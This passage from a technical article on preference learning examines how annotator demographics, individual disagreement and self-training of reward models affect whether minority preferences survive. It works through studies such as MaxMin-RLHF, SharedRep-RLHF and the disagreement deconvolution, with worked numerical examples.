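Most of these differences are modest. If 30% of graduates accepted unequal treatment of a pair, a ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25% of people with a high school education did. Agis Lerner and colleagues chose the pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed most, so the figures do not describe ordinary moderation decisions. Race and LGBTQ+ identity made a clear difference only when workers guessed how the average American would answer.

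The researchers then trained models on each group's labels. These models were usually no better at predicting their own group's labels than models trained on another group's. We would expect this if the groups' judgments largely overlap, but it would be surprising if each group had its own standard of fairness.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Participants rated the replies for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. The study tested whether each of these five ratings differed by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and found significant differences in seven of the 20 combinations. Helpfulness ratings differed significantly only by age.

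They report that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably changes in odds, not in the ratings themselves. If half of the women rated a reply at or above some level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would mean about 45% of the men did. If half of the White participants rated a reply at or above some level of emotional awareness, 44% higher odds would mean about 59% of the Black participants did.

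People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the political and ethnic groups. A developer who collected labels only from women would still face most of the disagreement.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on these ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority votes. This supports preserving disagreement, but majority voting also cut the training set from 5,475 ratings to at most 1,761, and the smaller set may account for part of the difference.

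Two studies of social media posts found larger gaps. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that Black annotators would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators. If half of White annotators consider a tweet sexist, that ratio implies that 85% of Black annotators do, but if only 1% of White annotators do, it implies about 5%. The gap is therefore wider on borderline tweets than on clear ones, which helps to explain why differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in the labels.

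In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled posts about American elections. Political ideology had its strongest association with the label "speculation", at 0.27 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Squaring this number gives the share of variation in a yes-or-no label that a characteristic explains, so ideology explained about 7% of the variation in "speculation". Education and place of residence had weaker associations.

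### What the task lets people express

A study can detect a difference between groups only if the replies annotators choose between differ in ways the groups care about. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the 2025 study behind the Community Alignment dataset compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If a model writes both candidate replies and they resemble each other, annotators from different countries may be unable to show that they want different things. Existing preference datasets may therefore understate differences between groups.

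The form of the question put to annotators matters too. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let annotators accept as many replies as they liked. The 20 participants came from Malaysia's Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous communities. Three participants judged three replies to each of 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. On one prompt, about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted a practical reply, and two also accepted a reply about language and national identity.

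On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies had the support of two or more people. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards replies that a majority finds acceptable, and that such replies can reflect different cultural perspectives.

Cultural differences aren't needed to explain the 79%, however. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw. If they had accepted each reply independently with that probability, a reply would get at least two votes out of three 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such replies. Chua and colleagues did not test whether participants' backgrounds predicted which replies they accepted, and some of their age groups contained only one person.

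In 70% of cases, however, their participants accepted more than one reply to a prompt, which forced choices don't record. An annotator who chooses reply B in an ordinary preference pair may also find reply A acceptable, but her label is the same as that of someone who finds A unacceptable.

### How well a profile predicts a label

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten collections of labels to find out how much annotators' characteristics matter overall. Their regression splits the variation in labels into a part explained by the annotators' recorded characteristics, a part explained by the texts (some comments offend nearly everyone), and a remainder that neither explains.

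The table gives some of their results. Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on POPQUORN. The two toxicity datasets, by Sap and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, also record annotators' attitudes, and the second also records some of their behaviour.

| Labels | Annotators' characteristics | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
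| Toxicity of tweets (Sap and colleagues) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity of online comments (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

Annotators' characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation in any of the ten collections. When Hu and Collier applied a similar analysis to a survey of American voters, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes, so the method can detect strong patterns where they exist.

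The regression can also miss some of the effect of demographics, because it estimates one average effect for each characteristic, such as how much more offensive women find comments in general. If Democrats like one image more than Republicans do, and Republicans like another more by the same margin, the average difference is zero, although politics affects both ratings. Sirotkina, who used about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, found that different images divide different groups. On such material, the regression would understate the effect of politics.

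Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested a model that can represent such differences. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, White annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but this doesn't mean every White annotator does.

They used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 people, from Kumar and colleagues' data. Their basic model processes each comment in a shared network, then predicts each annotator's label with a separate output layer. A second version adds a layer for each demographic group, so it can process the same comment differently for men and women, for instance. A third version has the same extra layers but assigns annotators to groups at random.

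Grouping annotators by their real demographics was no more useful than grouping them at random. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs here from 0 to 100, the model scored 62.2 on women's labels without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, with no significant differences. But the model had already learned from about 17 labels per person, which may have provided any information that gender could have added. The test also treated each characteristic separately, so it would miss the effect of a combination, such as being an older woman without a degree.

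Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both weaknesses in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B on five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. Two of the tasks came from POPQUORN and a third from DICES-350, in which 104 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so differences in their labels cannot come from differences in what they read. Some versions of the model received each annotator's age, gender, race and education along with the text, and others received an ID number for each annotator.

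Demographic profiles slightly improved the model's predictions of how annotators it had already seen would label new texts. Annotator ID numbers improved these predictions much more, and adding profiles to the IDs did not substantially improve them further. For annotators the model had not seen, profiles gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

A further check found that the profiles had helped mainly with annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a 60-year-old Asian woman with a graduate degree, that description identifies her. For annotators with common profiles, there was no consistent or substantial gain. This explains the contrast, because the model had learned how particular individuals labelled rather than how demographic groups did.

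Other research suggests that demographics do matter for some material. The 2023 paper cites evidence that LGBTQ+ annotators find homophobic content more toxic, and the 2025 paper cites a study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotators' ID numbers did. Group membership probably matters more when a text is about the group. The five datasets mostly contained general text, and all their annotators were American.

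### How a real difference can explain so little

The studies that find group differences are compatible with those that find demographics have little predictive value. Suppose 500 older people and 500 younger people each choose between a brief reply and a detailed one, and 60% of the older people and 40% of the younger people choose the brief reply.

The groups differ by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The odds ratio is 2.25, further from 1 than any in the fairness study.

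If choosing the brief reply counts as 1 and choosing the detailed reply counts as 0, the overall variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because half of all 1,000 people choose the brief reply. Within each age group, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Age therefore explains 0.01 of the 0.25, or 4%, and the other 96% is variation among people in the same age group. Someone who guessed each person's choice from their age would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

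More annotators would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but wouldn't make age a better predictor. With 50,000 people split equally between the groups, even a gap of one percentage point would be statistically significant, but age would explain only 0.01% of the variation.

### What the unexplained part contains

As with the earlier datasets of sums and poems, the 96% that age doesn't explain could be entirely preference or entirely noise. Everybody may have a settled taste, or each older person may pick the brief reply 60% of the time and each younger person 40% of the time. Age explains 4% in either case, and only asking the same people again would show which is true.

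Hu and Collier suggest that much of the unexplained variation comes from things the datasets don't record, such as annotators' personality, experience, and moral and political beliefs. Their regression cannot separate the effects of these from misclicks, so a developer cannot use the fact that demographics predict labels poorly as evidence that self-training removes only noise.

The experiment with ID numbers is better evidence. If people of the same background differed only by chance, knowing which of them was labelling a new text would not help predict the label. In the 2025 study it helped considerably, so some of the variation must come from stable differences between individuals. The ID numbers also helped the model predict how much annotators would disagree about a text.

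Annotators can differ consistently for reasons other than opinion, though. They may use a five-point scale differently, and a spammer who always gives the same answer is also easy to predict from an ID number. The result shows that some of the variation demographics don't explain is systematic, but not how much of that variation is legitimate disagreement.

### Why one label per group is not enough

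A significant difference between groups does not justify replacing each group's labels with its most common answer. In the version of the example where everyone has a fixed preference, giving everyone the same reply satisfies 500 of the 1,000 people. Giving older people the brief reply and younger people the detailed one satisfies 600. The other 400, older people who want detail and younger people who want brevity, still get the reply they don't want.

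An audit by age would not reveal the lost preferences. It would show that the second model satisfies 60% of each age group, which looks fair, and the developer might conclude that nobody's preferences had been lost.

Even when groups are sharply divided on a political question, many members of each don't share their group's majority view. In a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth cited by Chua and colleagues, 73% of Malay respondents supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. One label per group would fail to represent about a quarter of the Malay respondents and a third of those from East Malaysia.

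There can still be good reasons to consult particular groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests giving more weight to annotators from a minority when a text especially affects that minority. The case for this depends on who bears the consequences, not on whether the annotators' labels are easy to predict.

The make-up of the annotator pool also matters more than the 4% suggests, because a majority vote can turn a small difference in averages into the opposite label. Suppose four-fifths of the annotators are young and four-fifths of the users are old. Then 44% of the annotators prefer the brief reply (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%), so a large panel votes for the detailed one. But 56% of the users prefer the brief one, so a self-trained model that matched the panel perfectly would give most users the reply they like less.

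## What self-training and reward models do to minority preferences

A reward model trained on everyone's labels retains some information about how divided people are, because the gap between its scores for two answers depends on how many people preferred each one. Retraining the model on its own labels can remove this information, though some of it is already lost in ordinary training.

### From 70/30 to 100/0

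Suppose 70% of people prefer brief explanations and 30% prefer detailed ones, and nothing in their requests shows which kind of person is asking. A developer collects many pairs of replies, one brief and one detailed, with one label per pair. About 70% of the labels favour the brief reply. Because each pair has only one label, the split is visible only across the whole dataset.

A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two kinds of people, so it fits one score gap to all the pairs. If P is the probability it gives to the brief reply, the average penalty is

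−0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P).

This is lowest when P = 0.7, which gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At that point, the labels for brief replies widen the gap exactly as much as the labels for detailed replies narrow it.

The model then labels new pairs of the same kind. The brief reply scores higher on every pair, so every pseudo-label favours it. If the developer retrains on these labels alone, the penalty keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, just as it does after a majority vote.

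Keeping the human labels in the training data limits the effect but does not prevent it. Suppose humans label 15% of the data, the share SER starts with, and the model labels the other 85%. The brief reply then wins in 0.15 × 70% + 85% = 95.5% of the pairs. The 30% minority supplies only 4.5% of the labels, and the best-fitting gap rises to 3.05. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

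| People who prefer the more popular reply | Score gap from human labels | Labels for that reply after self-training | Score gap after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% | 2.75 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 95.5% | 3.05 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 99.3% | 4.89 |

With human labels only, the score gap for a 95/5 split is about seven times the gap for a 60/40 split. After self-training, it is less than twice as large, so it is much harder to tell from the scores how divided people are.

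SER's confidence filter would admit many pairs that divide annotators if its scores matched the shares of annotators who preferred each answer. Huang and colleagues convert each answer's score to a number between 0 and 1, then apply thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 to the two answers separately. If the 0.85 gap for a 70/30 split lies evenly around zero, the scores are 0.42 and −0.42, which convert to 0.60 and 0.40, so the pair counts as a confident judgment. Even a 60/40 split just passes. Under the strictest thresholds they tried, 0.75 and 0.25, a pair would need a 90/10 split. SSRM, by He and colleagues, requires a probability of 0.8 for the comparison itself, so it would exclude a 70/30 split but admit an 85/15 one.

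Real scores may not match the shares, especially since SER's seed models were often wrong. They also may not be centered on zero, because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the gap between the two scores. For example, scores of 2.42 and 1.58 have nearly the same gap as before but convert to 0.92 and 0.83, so this pair would fail the first test.

A wider gap leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so if a developer always gives users the top-scoring reply, the 30% who want detail lose out with or without self-training. The gap matters when the developer uses the scores in reinforcement learning, which usually includes a penalty, with its strength set by a constant β, for moving too far from the original model. According to the formula in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026), the ideal trained model produces each reply with a probability proportional to its original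 probability times exp(score/β).

Suppose the original model gives brief and detailed replies equally often. With a strong penalty (β = 1), a gap of 0.85 leads to 70% brief replies and a gap of 3.05 leads to 95.5%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), a gap of 0.85 already leads to 99.98%. Self-training therefore does the most additional harm when the penalty is strong, because under a weak penalty ordinary reinforcement learning has already eliminated almost all the detailed replies.

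### When the minority's preference survives

The split survives if the developer records the model's probability for each answer instead of only its top answer. In the example, this "soft label" would be 70% brief and 30% detailed. Retraining on such labels gives the same average penalty as the human labels did, so the gap stays at 0.85. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) describes soft labels as a common tool in semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled dataset with a large unlabelled one. But many of these methods then "sharpen" the labels by shifting probability toward the more likely answer, in the extreme case giving it 100%.

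Soft labels also depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. If an overconfident seed model gives the brief reply a probability of 90%, the soft labels reduce the minority from 30% to 10%. Even accurate soft labels preserve only the size of the minority and don't help an assistant work out which users belong to it.

Self-training also does no harm if the prompt reveals whose preference applies. Suppose people who want brevity ask for "one sentence", people who want detail ask for "a full explanation", and annotators follow the request 90% of the time. The reward model can learn to favour brief replies to the first kind of prompt and detailed replies to the second. When self-training turns the 90/10 split into 100/0 for each kind of prompt, it removes the annotators' mistakes, and everybody gets the kind of reply they asked for. A user profile or an earlier conversation could supply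 the same information.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". This includes an annotator's identity, the objective she was applying, and random slips, so the paper's results cover both noise and disagreement.

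They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) × Σ_b p(a, b),

where A is the set of possible answers and p(a, b) is the probability that a person prefers a to b. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

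A Borda count can differ from a majority vote when there are more than two answers. Suppose 60% of people like a brief reply best, then a medium one, then a long one. The other 40% like the medium reply best, then the long one, then the brief one.

| Reply | Preferred to brief | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
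| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief reply beats each of the others in a majority vote, but the medium one has the highest Borda count and gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda counts, which don't always rank first an option that wins every head-to-head vote. Here that weakness arguably favours the minority, who strongly dislike the brief reply.

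Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives the medium reply about a 58% chance of beating the brief one, although only 40% of people prefer it. Self-training would reinforce this result, because the model labels pairs by its own scores. If a filter let such pairs through, every pseudo-label would favour the medium reply, erasing the view of the 60% majority who prefer the brief one.

Borda counts can also differ from the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and the replies bring the following benefits, in invented units.

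| Reply | Benefit to high-income users | Benefit to low-income users | Average benefit | Users who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Gives other advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Explaining the grant has more than twice the average benefit, but a reward model would score it 1.39 points lower. The labels record which reply people prefer, not how much it helps them, so they would be the same even if the grant were worth 10,000 units to a low-income student. Pseudo-labels would then turn the 80/20 split into unanimous opposition to mentioning the grant.

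The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average benefit are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Random mistakes in judging replies could meet this condition, so there is a reason to expect standard training to handle simple noise well. The grant example doesn't meet the condition, because opinions of the grant reply vary far more than opinions of the other.

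Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer would need other information, such as ratings of how much each reply helped. They acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide. It would also encourage annotators to exaggerate, although they have some reason to misreport their preferences under Borda counts too.

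Their own method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each reply, much like the distributional model that Zhang and colleagues tested. They tried it on Anthropic's early dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the distributional model did so on 32% when the researchers ranked replies by their average predicted scores, but on 13% when they used the bottom 1% of those scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

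Ranking replies by the bottom of the range protects people who strongly object to a reply, even if they are few. But it treats labeling mistakes the same way as real objections, so careless labels could also lower the rank of a good reply.

### Optimising for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with one for each group of annotators. The developer chooses the number of groups, and an expectation–maximisation algorithm sorts the annotators into them. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrains each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Dan and Eva, who preferred friendly replies in the earlier example, could get a reward model of their own instead of a low reliability score.

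The second stage trains the assistant. At each step, the program finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant's replies the lowest average score, then adjusts the assistant to raise that score. This follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well the worst-off do.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the problem by training a single reward model on two groups with different preferences and varying the ratio between the groups. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators.

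| Majority to minority in the training data | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

At 10 to 1, the model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would. The damage shows up in the average only because the average weights both groups equally. On a test set with the same 10 to 1 ratio as the training data, accuracy would be (10 × 71.6 + 42.0) / 11 = 68.9%, slightly higher than with balanced groups, so a developer who looked only at that score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

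MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority than a single reward model. GPT-4 compared its replies with those of the original model on 50 prompts, once for each group's preferences. It chose the MaxMin-RLHF replies 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. An assistant trained with a single reward model on the 10 to 1 data won 55.1% of the time for the first group and 45.1% for the second. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

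A reply can't be both brief and detailed. Suppose 70% of users prefer one and 30% prefer the other, equally strongly, and the assistant can't tell who is asking. The egalitarian rule then leads it to give each reply half the time. Compared with always giving the majority's reply, this raises the minority's chance of getting the reply it prefers from 0% to 50%, but lowers the majority's from 100% to 50%. The share of all users who get the reply they want falls from 70% to 50%. Whether that is fairer depends on how much each group suffers from the wrong reply, which preference comparisons don't record.

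The rule also requires comparing scores between groups. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model leaves all its predicted choices unchanged, but could change which group counts as worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues, who developed a successor to MaxMin-RLHF, restrict the form of the reward models to make the comparison well defined, but equal scores still may not mean equal satisfaction.

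Their main criticism is that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small minorities. In their replication of the film review experiment, it came close to treating the groups equally only once the minority reached about 20%. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, so a small group gets an inaccurate one, and the assistant then learns to satisfy preferences that the group's members don't have.

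SharedRep-RLHF learns features of replies from everyone's labels and uses each group's own labels only to estimate how much that group values each feature. A developer with few labels from a minority can still learn from the majority's labels what a concise reply looks like. The table compares the minority's average scores under the two methods on film reviews and GSM8K mathematics problems. Training with the true preferences instead of estimated ones reached 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the mathematics.

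| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better with small minorities, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%. The simulated groups also suited SharedRep-RLHF because they shared some preferences. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, but both gave some weight to correct answers.

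SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the developer already knows who belongs to which group, although the older method could be used to find this out. Both methods also need extra data to identify the worst-off group. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the amount that suffices grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how much the worst-off group differs from the next, so halving Δ multiplies that amount by 16.

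### Evidence on groups and disputed replies

Unlike these two studies, Zhu and colleagues used pseudo-labels, and they found that semi-supervised learning tends to help most where a model is already accurate. If the model starts with few errors on a group of items, it learns from mostly correct pseudo-labels, but if it starts with many, it trains on its own mistakes. Their upper limit on the final error includes the initial model's error multiplied by the share of unlabelled items. If 90% of items are unlabelled, that term is 9 percentage points for a group with 10% initial error and 36 for one with 40%.

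The benefit ratio is the improvement in accuracy from self-training divided by the improvement from having all the true labels. If a model starts at 60% accuracy, reaches 75% with self-training and would have reached 80% with all the labels, the ratio is 15/20, or 75%. A negative ratio means that self-training reduced accuracy.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues started with 400 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and divided the results by toxicity and the race mentioned. The ratio was negative for three of the eight combinations, including −14% for non-toxic comments mentioning Latin people and −10% for toxic comments mentioning white people. When they doubled the number of labels and balanced the groups, all eight ratios were positive, between 4% and 25%. The ratios are unstable with so little data, and the combinations with negative ratios changed from one setting to another.

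The groups here are the people mentioned in the comments, not the annotators, and the test assumes that each comment has a correct label. The experiment is evidence that self-training can benefit some groups more than others, not that it erases an annotator's opinion. The same mechanism could still affect preferences. A seed model trained on few labels from people who like detail will predict their choices badly, and its pseudo-labels will repeat the error.

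Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests. They then measured the correlation between people's average preference and the judgments of reward models and language models. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relationship. Across all the pairs, the correlation was 0.40 for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 and 0.24 for GPT-4o. On the 325 pairs that divided people most, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.03.

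Part of this fall is unavoidable. When 13 people prefer one reply and 12 the other, the average preference is close to zero and one person could reverse it, so even an excellent model would struggle to predict it. The average also does not show the split, which a developer would want to preserve. Still, Jiang and colleagues note that reward models often give very different scores to replies that people rate about equally, which would lead an assistant to favour one of them for no good reason. Self-training would widen such gaps, but the study did not compare reward models trained with and without pseudo-labels.

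Jiang and colleagues also argue that language models produce strikingly similar replies, which would leave people with minority tastes little to choose from. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this part of the study but do not examine the findings on ratings. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time and found that 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. But the models also produced many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. A model can therefore still give less popular answers even when its usual replies are very similar.

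### Moral and political judgments

Self-training has also scored high on moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applied ICM, which searches for labels that predict one another, to four models and two collections of moral judgments. One collection, Norm Bank, includes everyday claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM's labels matched at least 81% of the recorded judgments with every model. For three of the four models, training on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than training on human labels.

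On the other collection, ETHICS, training on ICM's labels matched training on human labels for most tasks. With Mistral 7B, ICM raised accuracy from 67% to 96% on commonsense judgments, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. The comparison with human labels is flawed, because the study describes the models trained on human labels as starting from chat versions and the self-trained ones from pretrained versions.

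These scores provide little evidence of how self-training affects moral minorities. ETHICS includes only items on which most of its labelers agreed (four out of five, for example) and excludes ambiguous ones, so it leaves out most of the questions on which self-training could override a minority. Norm Bank is presented as a record of what its participants thought, not a standard of right and wrong. A model that matches it has learned to predict the views of those participants, which other people may not share.

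Another result from the study suggests that self-training does not simply entrench prejudice. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted how often each method failed to affirm a right. Pretrained models failed on 12% of the statements, chat models on 10% and ICM on 4%. The failure rate fell by more than 60% for race and ethnicity and for socioeconomic status. It fell least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

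These failures did not increase, which suggests that self-training does not always amplify the attitudes of dominant groups. But the test suits ICM unusually well. The desired answer is the same for every identity, so a program that affirmed every statement would get a perfect score, and ICM favours labels that follow one rule. The researchers also did not test a model trained on human labels, so the result doesn't show that ICM is less prejudiced than annotators. Like the comments about race, the statements are about minority groups, whereas the annotators who disagree about a moral question may belong to any group.

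Political claims are a harder test because the two sides want different labels. In the experiments by Canavan and colleagues described earlier, most unsupervised methods sorted statements by political leaning when the question was about facts. They were about as confident on political claims as on mathematics.

These findings suggest how self-training could erase one side of a political dispute. If a program sorts value claims by political side and labels them confidently, a confidence filter will keep the labels, and an assistant trained on them could learn to endorse one side's claims throughout. This is a prediction, because Canavan and colleagues did not train an assistant or fine-tune any model on the labels. For comparison, they did train some supervised methods with a target of 0.5 for each political claim, halfway between true and false. A developer could also use this soft label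 in self-training if she can identify the contested claims.

### Which steps have direct evidence

A 70/30 split becomes 100/0 whenever a model gives every pair its likelier label and the filter keeps those pairs. How often that happens in SER is unknown, because Huang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on which reply scores higher, not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved how a reward model combines conflicting preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the harm to a minority when one model learns from both the minority and the majority. Neither result depends on self-training, and the second comes from simulated annotators. Zhu and colleagues measured uneven effects of pseudo-labels, but on tasks with a correct answer.

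The remaining step is an inference, because none of these studies had people with minority preferences compare an assistant trained on pseudo-labels with one trained on the original human labels.

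## Tests that can separate removed noise from lost disagreement

Agreement with reference labels cannot show whether self-training removed mistakes or opinions, because both can produce the same score. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that researchers should consider disagreement when they test models as well as when they train them. To do that, a developer needs more information than one anonymous label per item provides. She can ask the same people again, record who gave each label, collect several labels for each item, or recheck the labels that self-training changed.

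### Asking the same people again

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated labels to correct test scores. They score a model against each person's primary label, the one she would give most often if she judged the same item attentively many times without remembering her earlier answers. For a yes-or-no task, the method extends the earlier arithmetic about slips and has four steps:

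1. Estimate the flip rate p, the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. If people contradict themselves on a share r of repeated questions, then p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Correct the observed labels. If a share s of the labels say "yes", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "yes" is (s − p) / (1 − 2p), or zero if s is smaller than p.
3. Draw about ten labels per item from the corrected shares to make a new test set.
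4. Score the model against every one of these labels, using any standard measure.

Few projects can repeat every question to every annotator, so Gordon and colleagues pool the repeats from items with similar levels of disagreement. Their main example is 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit. Between four and ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and the data include 100,696 repeated labels. On comments with roughly a six-to-four vote for "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. The corrected share for "toxic" is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65%. The minority falls from 40% to 35%, so most of the disagreement remains after the correction.

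This correction distinguishes the imagined dataset of sums from the one of poems, which no agreement rate could do. People contradict themselves on 42% of the sums, which implies a flip rate of 30%, so the corrected share for the right answer is (0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) = 100%. People never contradict themselves on the poems, so the split stays at 70 to 30.

Suppose a baseline gives the more common answer on 80% of items and a self-trained model gives it on every item. The self-trained model leads by 20 points in both datasets when scored against the majority vote of a very large panel. When scored against primary labels, it still leads by 20 points on the sums (100% to 80%), but by only 8 on the poems (70% to 62%), where three in ten labels differ from the more common answer.

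Gordon and colleagues first applied the correction to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority's answer, and so gets a perfect score on an ordinary test. For toxicity, they used ROC AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Measure | Against all the original labels | Against estimated primary labels |
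|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The difference between the last two columns estimates noise, and the difference between the last column and a perfect score estimates stable disagreement. On the credibility task, noise accounts for about 13 points and disagreement for 37. On adult content, almost all of the variation is disagreement.

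A real toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.973 on the ordinary test to 0.726 against primary labels. Its recall, the share of toxic comments it catches, fell from 0.827 to 0.499. The paper's abstract reports a drop from 0.95 to 0.73, but those figures compare the best published model with the imaginary classifier.

The correction is imperfect. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, using each person's most common answer as their primary label. It closed 27.4% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy estimate and the accuracy measured against those primary labels.

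The danger is larger when a dataset has no repeated labels, because Gordon and colleagues then estimate the flip rate from how badly other people's labels predict each person's, using a technique from recommender systems. They acknowledge that this works poorly for stable opinions that no group shares. If Dan, the careful annotator from earlier, were the only one who liked friendly replies, the method would count his taste as noise. On adult content, it put the flip rate at 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated labels. At 22.6%, the formula reduces a settled minority of 20% to nothing, so a developer who relied on this estimate could erase a minority from the test as well as from the model.

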